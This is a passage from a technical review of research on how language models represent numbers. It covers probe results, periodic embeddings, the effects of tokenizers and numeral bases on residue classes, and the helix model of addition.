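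Both words and other numbers contribute to the classes. Kappa is 45.0 with one number per segment, where only the surrounding words can distinguish one number from another, and 28.8 with swapped numbers, where only the neighbouring numbers can. Some English phrases reveal a number's last digit. For example, 21st, 22nd and 23rd have different endings, and Llama 3's tokenizer makes the ending a separate token. But the experiment removes whole categories of co-occurrence, so it cannot show which phrases matter.

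Seasonal words restored the month ring after its pairs were deleted, but other words help less with numbers. When numbers have no access to one another, kappa for the last digit drops by nearly half, although the odd-even probe loses only about 10 points.

### Side effects of the alterations

The alterations overlap, so one cannot add up their effects. Where numbers are close together, a segment with one number is very short, so part of the loss in that run may come from missing words. A window of 8 tokens removes most of the other numbers along with the distant words.

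Some of the alterations also break up long numbers. For example, a limit of one number token per segment separates the 173 and the 5 that make up 1735. The swap can split numbers too, because the borrowed tokens keep their order but fill slots that belonged to numbers of other lengths. One part of a year may end up in a price and the other in a page number. The swap therefore somewhat damages the relations between numbers, so 28.8 is probably an underestimate of what those relations contribute.

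Short windows may also reduce the amount of training. If the model makes no predictions across window edges, as with separate short documents, it learns to predict 50% of the tokens with windows of 2, compared with 98% with windows of 64. This could explain some of the difference between 40.6 and 72.0.

A low kappa might also mean that the model encodes the information in a form that a linear probe cannot use. Fu and colleagues checked this with two nonlinear probes, a small neural network and a recursive feature machine (a kernel method that learns which input directions matter). For the last digit, the two probes reach 83.8 and 90.0 on the unaltered model, 29.8 and 33.4 after the swap, and 0.1 and 0.6 after the redraw. The runs rank essentially the same as with the linear probe, so the alterations remove the information.

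The shape of the classes is probably not the only reason the linear probe scores low on n mod 5. If it were, the nonlinear probes should do much better, but they score only 62.5 and 65.4 on the unaltered model, about the same as the linear probe. However, the nonlinear probes may also score low because 1,000 numbers are very few examples from which to learn a complicated boundary.

The unaltered model's kappa for n mod 4 is 34.7, which Fu and colleagues call nontrivial. Parity is enough to explain it, since a probe that distinguishes only odd from even numbers can guess the remainder mod 4 correctly half the time, which gives a kappa of 33. For n mod 3, 7 and 9, kappa is slightly below zero. At this scale, the number embeddings seem to contain the last digit and hardly any other information about remainders.

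### What counting the same text gives

Fu and colleagues built the word2vec embeddings and the positive PMI (PPMI) table from the same text. For the last digit, kappa is 27.1 for PPMI and 29.3 for word2vec, about a third of the Transformer's. For odd versus even, it is 54.4 for PPMI and 40.7 for word2vec.

Knowledge of round numbers could account for most of this. Suppose a probe recognizes every number that ends in 0 or 5, which is a fifth of all numbers. PPMI's kappa of 54.4 for odd and even means 77% correct, so if the probe is always right about the round numbers, it is right about 71.5% of the others. Each correct answer leaves four possible last digits, and a guess among them succeeds a quarter of the time. The accuracy for the last digit is then

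0.2 + 0.8 × 0.715 × 0.25 = 0.343

which is a kappa of 27.0, almost exactly PPMI's score. The same calculation gives 29.3 for the Transformer trained on swapped numbers, which scored 28.8. For the unaltered Transformer it gives 33, far below the actual 85.4. So the unaltered model clearly distinguishes numbers ending in 3 from numbers ending in 7, while the PPMI table may not. Other mixtures of right and wrong answers would produce the same totals, and a breakdown of the probe's errors by digit would settle the matter.

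A Transformer trained on windows of 2 tokens can learn only which token follows which, yet it reaches 40.6. Pair counts must therefore contain more information about the last digit than a probe can recover from the PPMI table. PPMI may lose some of this information because it ignores word order, or it may be a poor way of using counts. On the analogy puzzles of Karkada, Simon and colleagues, the PPMI table did clearly worse than M*. Fu and colleagues did not test M*, the table on which the counting theory relies.

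Even so, counts of adjacent token pairs account for less than half of the unaltered model's kappa. The rest depends on longer contexts, which add pairs of distant tokens and combinations of three or more tokens. Word2vec already uses pairs several words apart and does no better than PPMI. This suggests that the combinations matter more, but the evidence is weak because word2vec differs from a Transformer in many other ways.

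A more informative baseline would also apply each alteration to the counts. One could compute embeddings from the swapped text, or count only pairs inside the same segment, and check whether the scores fall in the same order as the Transformer's. If they did, the counts would predict how a trained model responds to changes in its text, even if the predicted scores were too low overall.

### The same text, different networks

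The counting theory uses only the text, so it makes the same prediction for every network trained on that text. Fu and colleagues tested this by changing the network and the optimizer, the rule that turns prediction errors into weight changes, while keeping the text fixed. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, scales each weight's step according to that weight's recent gradients. Muon treats a matrix of weights as a whole and evens out the update so that steps in all directions are similar in size.

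For the Transformer, kappa for the last digit is 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with AdamW. Gated DeltaNet also scores higher with Muon, at 77.8 against 69.7. Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, scores higher with AdamW, at 80.1 against 76.7. Fu and colleagues report one value for each combination, without any spread between random seeds, so the small difference for Mamba-2 could be noise, though the 13-point gap for the Transformer is less likely to be.

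Muon affects the embeddings indirectly. According to *convergent llama 300M muon isolate*, Muon updates the two-dimensional weight matrices and AdamW updates the embeddings. Both Transformers therefore train their number embeddings with the same rule, so the difference between those embeddings must come from the layers above. Those layers determine which properties of a number help with the next prediction, and so which properties training builds into the embedding.

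The LSTM varies far more, from near chance in its standard form to 39 with residual connections. Fu and colleagues conclude that the architecture causes the failure, not a lack of capacity, because a smaller 4-layer version does equally badly. That doesn't follow, since a larger network might still do well. The LSTM is also the smallest of the networks, with 101 million parameters outside the embedding table against 189 million for the Transformer. The residual connections are much better evidence for an architectural cause, because they add a path through the network without adding weights.

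It would also help to know how well the plain LSTM predicts ordinary text. Deep LSTMs without residual connections are hard to train. If this one learned little beyond token frequency for any kind of word, its failure would not be specific to numbers.

The last-digit scores of networks trained on identical text range from about 0 to 85. The text determines what a model can learn, but the architecture and the optimizer affect how much of it ends up in the embeddings. For numbers, at least, no calculation from the text alone can predict the geometry of every model.

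Štefánik and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that every model they compared has the same strongest waves, and that one model's number representations can largely replace another's. However, they compared only large pretrained Transformers, while the differences in Fu and colleagues' experiments come from small models with little training. The eight pretrained models that Fu and colleagues probed, including two based on Mamba, also all have nearly perfect scores for the last digit.

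The small models may therefore differ partly because some learn faster than others. In the Transformer, the power at periods 2, 5 and 10 and the accuracy of the probes rise smoothly throughout training, without the sudden jump seen in networks trained on modular arithmetic. The kappa of 72 with AdamW might reach 100 with more training. Model size does not seem to be the obstacle, since GPT-2 scores 99.9 for the last digit with only 124 million parameters.

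The model card lists public copies of the one-number run, saved every 200 million tokens until the end of training. With such copies for every run, one could check whether the curves of the altered models are slower or have levelled off. Levelling off would mean that the alteration permanently removed information, while a slower curve would mean that the remaining signals were sufficient but weak.

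### Learning to add afterwards

Fu and colleagues tested whether separable residue classes are useful by training two of the pretrained Transformers further on addition. One had learned from the unaltered text and the other from the text with redrawn numbers. The researchers chose addition because models of this size are too weak to be tested on general mathematics. They ran one experiment with 6-digit numbers and one with 9-digit numbers, and tracked loss and accuracy on 5,000 test problems.

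The model trained on unaltered text learned much faster in both experiments. Both models have the spectral peaks, so the peaks alone do not explain this advantage. Fu and colleagues cautiously suggest that better-separated classes could improve performance.

The two models differ in much more than their number embeddings. In the redrawn text, years, prices, page numbers and worked sums are all noise. Training on it does not reward a model for comparing two numbers, copying a number from earlier in a document or treating 173 and 5 as parts of one number. The model may have learned to ignore the context of numbers, which would make addition harder to learn. The model trained on unaltered text could learn addition faster because its attention layers already handle numbers, whatever the shape of its embeddings.

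A third model that started from random weights would show whether the unaltered text helps or the redrawn text hurts. One could test the embeddings separately by copying the unaltered model's number embeddings into the redrawn model before training it on addition. If the residue classes cause the difference, this should recover much of the lost speed, although the redrawn model's other layers may be unable to use embeddings they were not trained with.

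The eight other altered models allow another check without new pretraining. Their kappas for the last digit run from 28.8 to 77.2, and they have all learned from real numbers in some form. If residue classes speed up addition, these models should learn it in roughly the order of their kappas. The most informative comparison is between the model with 64-token windows and the one with at most 8 numbers per segment. Their kappas are close, at 72.0 and 77.2, but they had access to different parts of the text, so a large difference in how fast they learn addition would have to come from something other than the classes.

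## Number tokens: what the tokenizer and the numeral base decide

All the networks in the altered-text experiments use the Llama 3 tokenizer, which has a single token for each number from 0 to 999. Other models, such as Gemma, split numbers into single digits. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM does too, while OpenAI's latest open models, like Llama 3, have a token for every number of up to three digits.

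The choice of tokenizer is a confound because it limits what a researcher can measure. A model that reads single digits has only ten number tokens, so a researcher cannot look for a wave with period 10 across 1,000 number embeddings. The choice is also a cause, because it determines the prediction problems the model has to solve. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives the example of 347 + 231. A model with three-digit tokens has to produce 578 in one step, whereas Gemma 2 has to produce only one digit at a time. To study the tokenizer as a cause, Fu and colleagues trained Transformers only on addition.

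### Sums that wrap around at 1,000

With three-digit tokens, 345,678 becomes 345 and 678. To add 271,594, a model can add the groups separately. The last groups give 678 + 594 = 1,272, so the answer ends in 272 and 1 carries over. The first groups then give 345 + 271 + 1 = 617. Each output token is a sum mod 1000, with any whole thousand carried to the next group.

Waves suit this kind of sum. A wave with period 10 places the number n at an angle of 36° × n. If the model adds the angles of 678 and 594 and compares the result with the angle of every candidate answer, the candidates ending in 2 fit best. Dropping the thousand doesn't change the angle, since 1,000 steps of 36° make exactly 100 full turns. Waves with other periods can then single out 272 from the hundred candidates ending in 2. Because the embedding table also scores the answers, training the model to get sums right directly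 affects the number embeddings.

When every number is one token and no sum exceeds 999, the sums never wrap around. Fu and colleagues point out that the same answers are correct mod 1000 or mod 1111. The model could place the numbers along a line, use waves of almost any period, or memorize the answers.

### Nine digits, three digits and six

Fu and colleagues trained Transformers of the same design as before from random weights, each on 3 billion tokens of addition problems. They used both Muon and AdamW, with two random seeds for each. The long task used numbers with one to nine digits. The short task used all 500,500 pairs with a sum of at most 999, and each pair appeared about 1,000 times in training.

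On the long task, both optimizers produced the same sharp peaks, and kappa was nearly perfect for mod 2, mod 5 and mod 10. Networks of the same kind trained on web text scored clearly lower for mod 5 and mod 10.

On the short task, the outcome varied with the seed and the optimizer. Muon produced peaks at periods unrelated to 2, 5 and 10. With AdamW, one seed suddenly began to solve unseen sums after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, while the other never did and did not learn all its training sums. Kappa stayed near chance for every modulus, so the run that learned to add did so without separable residue classes. A circular probe projects each embedding onto a plane and picks the nearest of ten directions 36° apart. It identified 84% of last digits after training on the long task and 11% after training on the short one.

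The short-task result fits the earlier finding that GPT-2 XL develops no peaks when it learns addition from scratch, because that experiment also used only single-token numbers. When Zhou and colleagues gave a randomly initialized model the number embeddings of a pretrained one, it reached perfect test accuracy. Periodic embeddings therefore help with single-token addition too, even though training on the task does not reliably produce them.

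The two tasks differ in more than tokenization, since the short one has few enough sums to memorize and the long one has a practically unlimited supply. Fu and colleagues made a closer comparison by training on 6-digit addition with two tokenizers. The network developed the peaks and the separable classes with three-digit tokens, but developed neither with six-digit tokens, which turn most of the numbers into single tokens.

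This is better evidence for the role of the tokenizer, but a six-digit tokenizer needs about a million number tokens. With 1,024 coordinates each, their embeddings take up about a billion weights, nearly eight times as many as the usual embedding table. Each token also occurs roughly 2,000 times less often in the same amount of addition data, so many of the embeddings may have stayed close to their random starting values. One could avoid these problems by keeping the three-digit task and changing only the rule, so that 678 + 594 gives 272. If wrapping around is what matters, the peaks should then appear with the same 1,000 tokens.

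### What pair counts predict for addition

Addition is a hard case for the counting theory. Suppose the last three-digit groups of the two numbers are random. If the first number ends in 678, the last group of the sum is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 possibilities, because the second number is unknown. The same holds for every other pair among the three groups. No pair occurs together more often than chance, so M* is zero for all of them and predicts no residue classes. The relation appears only when all three groups are considered together.

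The front groups do have pair statistics, since large numbers have large sums, but these depend on size and not on the last digit. The near-perfect probe results after the long task must therefore come from combinations of three or more tokens. On their project page, Fu and colleagues describe co-occurrence in text and multi-token addition as two separate routes to separable classes. Ordinary text contains some addition, so a model pretrained on web text may have used both.

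### Why 2, 5 and 10 in particular

Sums mod 1000 explain why waves help, but not why these periods dominate. Any wave with period 1000/k, for a whole number k, wraps around correctly. For example, k = 137 gives a wave that repeats every 7.3 numbers. Fu and colleagues argue that the task pushes the embeddings towards a high Φ(1000), and hence a substantial Φ(T) for every T that divides 1000. But each residue class mod 1000 contains just one of the 1,000 numbers, so Φ(1000) is the total power of all the waves except the constant one. This total is large for any embeddings that tell the numbers apart. A high Φ(1000) therefore doesn't guarantee a substantial Φ(10), which in random vectors would be only about 9/999, or 0.9%, of the total.

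In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to compute a + b mod n for prime, composite and power-of-2 values of n. The networks always learned waves, and the number of waves grew with the logarithm of n. The modulus otherwise seemed to have little effect on what the networks finally learned. From this, one would expect a sum mod 1000 to give a handful of arbitrary periods.

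The direction in which a tokenizer groups digits offers a more specific reason. *IGC* (2025) examined Llama 3.1 8B's tokens and confirmed that digits are grouped in threes from the left. The sum 678,912 + 543,210 is 1,222,122, which becomes 122, 212 and 2. The last token is the sum mod 10, so the model has to use the last digits of 912 and 210 to produce it. All four-digit and seven-digit numbers end in a one-digit token, and about 60% of sums of two random six-digit numbers have seven digits.

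*Tokenization counts* (2024) found that large models make different characteristic errors in arithmetic when digits are grouped from the left than when they are grouped from the right. Repeating the addition experiments with digits grouped from the right, so that the groups always line up, would show whether wrapping around at 1,000 is enough to produce periods 2, 5 and 10.

### Addition in bases 15 and 16

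Fu and colleagues also changed the numeral system, training networks on 6-digit addition in base 10, base 15 and base 16. Probes on the base-10 network were perfect for mod 2, 5 and 10, and those on the base-15 network were perfect for mod 3, 5 and 15. The base-16 network had peaks at arbitrary periods, and its probes performed at chance.

The base matters, since mod 3 is learnable in base 15 but doesn't appear in base 10. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports a similar effect on a different task. Networks learning division by 3 needed about one-seventh as many training integers in bases 6 and 12, which are multiples of 3, as in other bases.

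Fu and colleagues explain their results with the Chinese remainder theorem. If two numbers have no common factor, the remainders on division by each of them determine the remainder on division by their product. For example, the last digit of 7 + 8 must be odd, because odd plus even is odd, and divisible by 5, because 7 and 8 leave remainders of 2 and 3 on division by 5, which add up to 5. The only such digit is 5. Base 10 thus splits into independent problems mod 2 and mod 5, and base 15 into problems mod 3 and mod 5. Base 16 has no such split because 16 is a power of 2, and Fu and colleagues conclude that the network has too little incentive to learn even mod 2.

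That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. In base 16, as in base 10, the parity of a sum depends only on the parity of the two numbers, and knowing it rules out half the candidates. Remainders mod 4 and mod 8 narrow the choice further. The remainder mod 8 determines the other two, so the three aren't independent, but a network could still use them. The theorem doesn't quite fit the base-10 result either, because the coprime factors for a sum mod 1000 are 8 and 125, not 2 and 5.

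Other tasks show that networks can learn divisibility by powers of 2 in power-of-2 bases. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained small Transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two integers. In base 2, the network learned to give the correct answer when it was 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64, and for no other value up to 100. Bases 4 and 1024 also gave seven correct values. In base 1024, the symbols don't show whether they stand for even numbers, so the network had to learn which ones do. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) studied the Collatz sequence, which halves each even number and replaces each odd number n with 3n + 1. Networks learned it more easily in bases divisible by a large power of 2, and even those working in odd bases grouped their inputs by their final binary digits. Recognizing divisibility by 2 helps much more directly in both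 tasks than in addition, so these results show only that a power-of-2 base doesn't prevent networks from learning it.

A network that scores at chance on the mod 2 probe in base 16 may still encode parity. A wave with a period of 16 places the digits around a circle with even and odd alternating, so no straight line can separate them, even though the wave distinguishes all 16 digits. A network could add perfectly with such a wave and fail the mod 2 probe. This would match the arbitrary waves that McCracken and colleagues found, in which case base 16 is the normal result and bases 10 and 15 need explaining.

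Grouping digits from the left also doesn't easily explain the failure in base 16. If the tokenizer grouped base-16 digits this way, many sums would end in a single-digit token, so classes mod 16 should be useful. Testing bases 9 and 25 would help, because they, like 16, can't be written as a product of coprime factors greater than 1. If the networks learned mod 3 in base 9 and mod 5 in base 25, the failure in base 16 would have some cause other than the lack of coprime factors.

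### Eight pretrained models

People write numbers in base 10, so if the base determines which remainders models learn, pretrained models should have separable classes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 but not modulo 3, 7 and 9. The linear probes that Fu and colleagues ran on eight such models test this. The table gives the probes' kappa in percent and how many numbers have their own token.

| Model | Single-token numbers | mod 2 | mod 5 | mod 10 | mod 4 | mod 8 | mod 3 | mod 7 | mod 9 |
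|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 819 | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 64.5 | 36.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 819 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 77.6 | 32.0 | −10.4 | −12.8 | −8.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,000 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 29.9 | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 877 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 49.5 | 99.4 | 5.7 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,000 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 53.6 | 73.7 | −10.1 | −1.1 |
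| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 999 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 41.4 | 48.5 | −8.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,000 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 1,000 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 95.4 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

The first three remainders depend only on the last digit, and every model encodes them. The remainder mod 4 depends on the last two digits and the remainder mod 8 on the last three, and the scores fall as more digits are needed. A probe that decoded n mod 4 perfectly and chose at random between the two possible remainders mod 8 would have a kappa of 43 for mod 8. Seven of the eight models score between 30 and 55, so their mod 8 results are little evidence that they encode more than n mod 4.

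A number's last digit gives almost no information about its residue mod 3, 7 or 9. Of the 100 numbers below 1,000 that end in a given digit, 34 fall into one residue class mod 3 and 33 into each of the others. A preference for round numbers, or any context that depends on the last digit, is therefore spread almost evenly over the three classes. Decimal text statistics would thus predict a kappa near zero. This prediction is right for the two GPT-2 models and for the small Transformer that Fu and colleagues trained on web text, but clearly wrong for Mamba-2.8B, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.

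A number has the same remainder mod 3 or mod 9 as the sum of its digits. But a linear probe would fail to recover the remainder from separate features for the hundreds, tens and units digits. For mod 3, each value of each digit is about equally common in all three classes, so the class means would almost coincide. The near-perfect scores need a feature that combines the digits, such as a wave with period 3 in the number itself.

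Charton's networks learned divisibility by 3 late. In base 1000, one of them first learned to recognize 2, 4, 8, 16, 5, 25 and their products. Its training loss then stayed flat for about 100 passes, after which its accuracy on pairs whose greatest common divisor is 3 rose from 0.2% to 93% within five passes. The base makes some remainders easy for a network to learn, and the network learns others later if the task keeps rewarding them.

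It isn't clear what in ordinary text would lead a model to represent numbers mod 3. Hours, months, minutes and dozens favour multiples of 12 and 60, which are all multiples of 3, while weeks favour multiples of 7. Worked arithmetic and computer code could also contribute. The counting theory can accommodate clocks and calendars because they affect which numbers occur together. One could compute M* for the number tokens in several kinds of text and apply the same probes to the resulting embeddings. If the embeddings from mathematical text separated the classes mod 3 and those from educational web text didn't, the difference between models might come from their training data.

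Fu and colleagues attribute the higher scores to scale or to newer models. Scale can't be the whole explanation, since Mamba-2.8B scores 99.4 for mod 3 and the larger Falcon-Mamba-7B only 48.5. Only DeepSeek-V3 does well on mod 7 and mod 9. It is by far the largest of the eight, but one model isn't enough to separate the effect of size from that of training text.

An embedding can also contain enough information to determine the remainder when the score is low. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe from fixed sine and cosine waves and trained it to identify the exact number. It was almost perfect on numbers it had not seen in training, in most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tested, and it failed completely when they shuffled the embeddings. Štefánik and colleagues later applied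 similar probes to the internal states of six models reading ordinary sentences, and accuracy was above 80% in all but two cases. The exact number determines its remainder mod 7, so the embedding probably does too. The score of −10 for Llama-3-8B therefore means that the embeddings are not arranged so that a linear probe can separate the classes mod 7.

OLMo 2 32B is an exception. It has single tokens for 0 to 999, like its smaller relatives, but its embeddings don't look much like waves, and the wave probe does poorly on them. It still got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. A tokenizer with single tokens for these numbers therefore doesn't guarantee waves, and a model can add and subtract accurately without waves in its input embeddings.

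### Gaps in the list of numbers

A Fourier transform needs consecutive numbers, whereas a linear probe can work with any set. Zhou and colleagues stopped at 520, which they give as the largest number with its own token in GPT-2 XL, but Fu and colleagues count 819 numbers with their own tokens. The two figures are compatible if every number up to 520 has a token and only some larger ones do. GPT-2's tokenizer builds its vocabulary from common strings, so the missing numbers are probably the rarer, less round ones. Treating the 819 numbers as consecutive would then shift the phase of a wave at every gap.

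The length of the list, N, also matters, because the identity that links Φ(T) to the distances between class means holds only when T divides N. The number 1,000 is divisible by 2, 5 and 10 but not by 3, 7 or 9, so the theorem does not cover the most surprising columns of the table. A list of 819 numbers has the opposite problem, since 819 is divisible by 3, 7 and 9 but not by 2, 5 or 10. A transform over 819 numbers has no wave with a period of exactly 2, so it would split a perfectly alternating pattern between the two nearest waves, each with about 40% of the power, and make the peak look much lower than it is. For models with all 1,000 tokens, using only the numbers 0 to 629 would solve the problem, because 630 is divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10.

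### Numbers of two or three tokens

Most numbers are longer than one token. Fu and colleagues probed the middle-layer state at the last token of numbers up to 999,999, in every model in the table except DeepSeek-V3. They call this a harder test because the last token doesn't determine the whole number. In Llama-3-8B, kappa was 99.1 for the last digit, 98.5 for mod 100 and 92.1 for mod 1000.

The last token is nearly enough to determine these remainders. Nine-tenths of the numbers up to 999,999 have six digits, and Llama's tokenizer ends each of these with a three-digit token, which is the remainder mod 1000. If the test numbers were spread evenly over the range, a probe that read only the last token would be right about 91% of the time. The three Llama models score 88.4%, 92.1% and 92.1%, so their scores are not evidence that information passes from the earlier tokens to the last one. GPT-2's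 98.1% is better evidence, because its tokenizer lacks many three-digit tokens and must often split a number elsewhere.

The remainder mod 7 does depend on the whole number, and all seven models scored at chance on it. They also fail at mod 7 for single tokens, so this is weak evidence about whether they combine tokens. Mod 3 would be a better test for Llama-3-8B and Mamba-2.8B, which succeed at it for single tokens. Since 1,000 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, a model would only need to add the remainders of the groups.

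*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) gives clearer evidence that models combine tokens. Levy and Geva trained a circular probe for each digit of the numbers up to 2,000, again reading the state at the last token. Mistral 7B has one token per digit, so its last token is only the final digit, as with years in Gemma. The probes still recovered every digit of the number in 92% of cases, averaged over all but the earliest layers, and in 91% for Llama 3 8B. Probes for digits in other bases typically got no more than 20% right. The two models split numbers differently but both represent decimal digits, which suggests that the base comes from how people write numbers rather than from token size.

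Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama 3 8B uses these circles. They gave it a sum such as 375 + 0 and rotated one digit's circle by half a turn, which should change a tens digit of 7 into a 2 and the answer into 325. The model gave the intended answer in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A similar intervention on a straight line of number values succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore influence the answer, but the partial failures suggest that the model also represents the number in some other form or has already passed part of it on by the layer where they intervened.

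## Number size: the helix and the spacing of the number line

Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 identify a number's last digit, but a model with only those waves could not distinguish 17 from 57. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a single shape, the generalized helix, that represents both a number's last digit and its size. It has a straight direction along which numbers grow, with circles of several periods wound around it.

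### A line and four circles

They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the 10,000 sums a + b in which both numbers run from 0 to 99. Each of these numbers is a single token in all three models. Accuracy was 80.5% for GPT-J, 77.2% for Pythia and 98.0% for Llama. The helix gives the internal state at the token for a as

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

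C is a matrix of coefficients fitted by linear regression, and each column is a direction in the model's space. The periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100. This gives nine functions of a, but the sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number, so only eight contribute to the fit.

The researchers found periods 2, 5 and 10 in the spectrum of GPT-J's states for the numbers 0 to 360. The peak at period 2 vanished when they made the list one number longer, because a list of odd length has no wave with exactly that period. They chose period 100 partly because the slow waves were strong and partly because people count in base 10. The spectrum could not have had a peak at exactly 100, because the waves over 360 numbers have periods of 360, 180, 120, 90 and so on.

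### Does the model add with it?

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced part of the internal state during a sum. For example, in 52 + 29 they would replace the state at "52" with the helix position of 17 and measure how much the model's score for 46, the answer to 17 + 29, rose. They compared the helix with the model's actual state for 17 and with three other approximations. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J.

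| Task | Actual state | Helix | Circles without the line | First nine principal components | Ninth-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

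For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the actual state, compared with 73% for the principal components. The helix does worse than the principal components on rounded division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on the equation, so the states contain structure that the helix misses. The straight direction adds only 0.38 to the score for addition.

The helix still beat the principal components when the researchers fitted it to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Removing the helix directions from the state did about as much damage as removing the whole state.

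The polynomial is a weak alternative to the helix, since it can change direction at most eight times, while a wave with period 2 changes direction at every number. A stronger alternative would give each units digit and each tens digit its own free position, without any waves. It would pass the same checks, because shuffling the numbers destroys digit structure too. The helix may therefore be a compact description of decimal digits, and these experiments don't show that the wave form matters.

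The Clock algorithm, named in earlier work on small networks, adds numbers by adding their angles. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two angles. The evidence for a sum helix is weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where Feucht and colleagues later traced addition to 28 neurons.

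GPT-J's mistakes fit this picture. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly ten too low and 27.9% exactly ten too high, as expected if it got the last digit from the short waves and sometimes misjudged the size. The researchers suggest that the circles protect against such imprecision. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's states with an R² of 0.997 and added numbers along it, which gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100. This is consistent with the quality of the fit. Over 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 means a typical error of about 1.6, and a sum combines three such errors and has to land within 0.5, which happens about 15% of the time. Štefánik and colleagues report that making a model's number waves more exact can reduce its arithmetic errors.

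### A circle that goes round once

A wave with period 100 does not repeat between 0 and 99, so over that range a circle with that period looks the same as an open arch. Only numbers above 99 could distinguish the two, but GPT-J's first principal component jumps at 100, and Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. They also fitted the circle without the numbers ending in 3 and found that those numbers fell in the expected positions, with 93 between 89 and 95, but any smooth curve would pass that test. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) similarly criticizes recent work that calls a set of points a manifold without establishing its curvature or topology, which includes whether a curve is open or closed.

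The open curve derived for historical years is a serious alternative to the circle. With an exponential kernel that shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 50 numbers, the numbers 0 to 99 have the same components as the list of years with s = 1, first a sine and then a cosine. A straight line plus a sine with period 100 explains more than 99.9% of the variance in the first component, and a cosine with period 100 explains 99.9% of the variance in the second. The slow part of the helix would therefore fit the output of a steadily falling kernel almost perfectly, even though the kernel does not repeat every 100 numbers.

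### A line or an arch

A kernel that falls more slowly does not straighten the curve. As s grows, the sine approaches half a cycle over the list and the cosine one full cycle. The components then carry about 61%, 15%, 7% and 4% of the variance. With the first component scaled to run from −1 to 1, the positions are approximately these:

| Number | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
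| 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 25 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 75 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | −0.5 |

The points lie on a parabola, so an exponential kernel always gives a curve. A plot of only the first component shows a fairly straight number line, slightly flattened at both ends.

The number line bends because the exponential kernel has a sharp peak. The squared distance between two embeddings is 2(C(0) − C(d)), where C is the kernel and d is the difference between the numbers. Near its peak, an exponential falls in proportion to d, so squared distances grow like d and distances grow like the square root of d. On a straight line, squared distances grow like d², which requires a kernel with a rounded peak much wider than the list of numbers.

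In GPT-J, the distance between the representations of two numbers grows roughly in proportion to their difference for the numbers 0 to 9, and more slowly over 0 to 99. This would be consistent with a rounded peak on a curve that bends over longer stretches, but the short-period waves also contribute to these distances. Counting how often the numbers 0 to 99 occur together would show what the text predicts, but no published work appears to have done so.

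### Which circles follow from counts

Token frequency accounts for the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 but not for the circles. An embedding that stored only token frequency would put 43 and 47 at nearly the same point, because neither is a round number, but they are 144° apart on a circle with period 10. The run by Fu and colleagues with randomly redrawn numbers is consistent with this, since the Transformer kept the peaks but lost the last digits.

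Zhou, Fu and colleagues state in *FoNE* that number embeddings primarily reflect token frequency. Frequency could account for most of the variance, but it cannot fully explain the embeddings of large models, which separate numbers by their last digit almost perfectly.

Co-occurrence could produce circles, but to match the helix, the counts would need to associate neighbouring last digits, such as 3 and 4, more strongly than distant ones, such as 3 and 8. If numbers with the same last digit occurred together more often than others, and all pairs of different digits were equally associated, the ten digits would be equally far apart and form no visible ring. Periods 10, 10/3, 5, 2.5 and 2 would then all have the same strength, whereas in GPT-J the strength of the waves roughly increases with their period. The helix fit leaves out periods 10/3 and 2.5, so it can't show how much of the full ten-digit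 pattern the model has.

No one appears to have predicted a full helix from counts. Karkada and colleagues list number lines among the curved shapes their theory is meant to explain, but worked out the case of years. Fu and colleagues computed embeddings from counts of numbers, but tested them for remainders, not size.

### How compressed the line is

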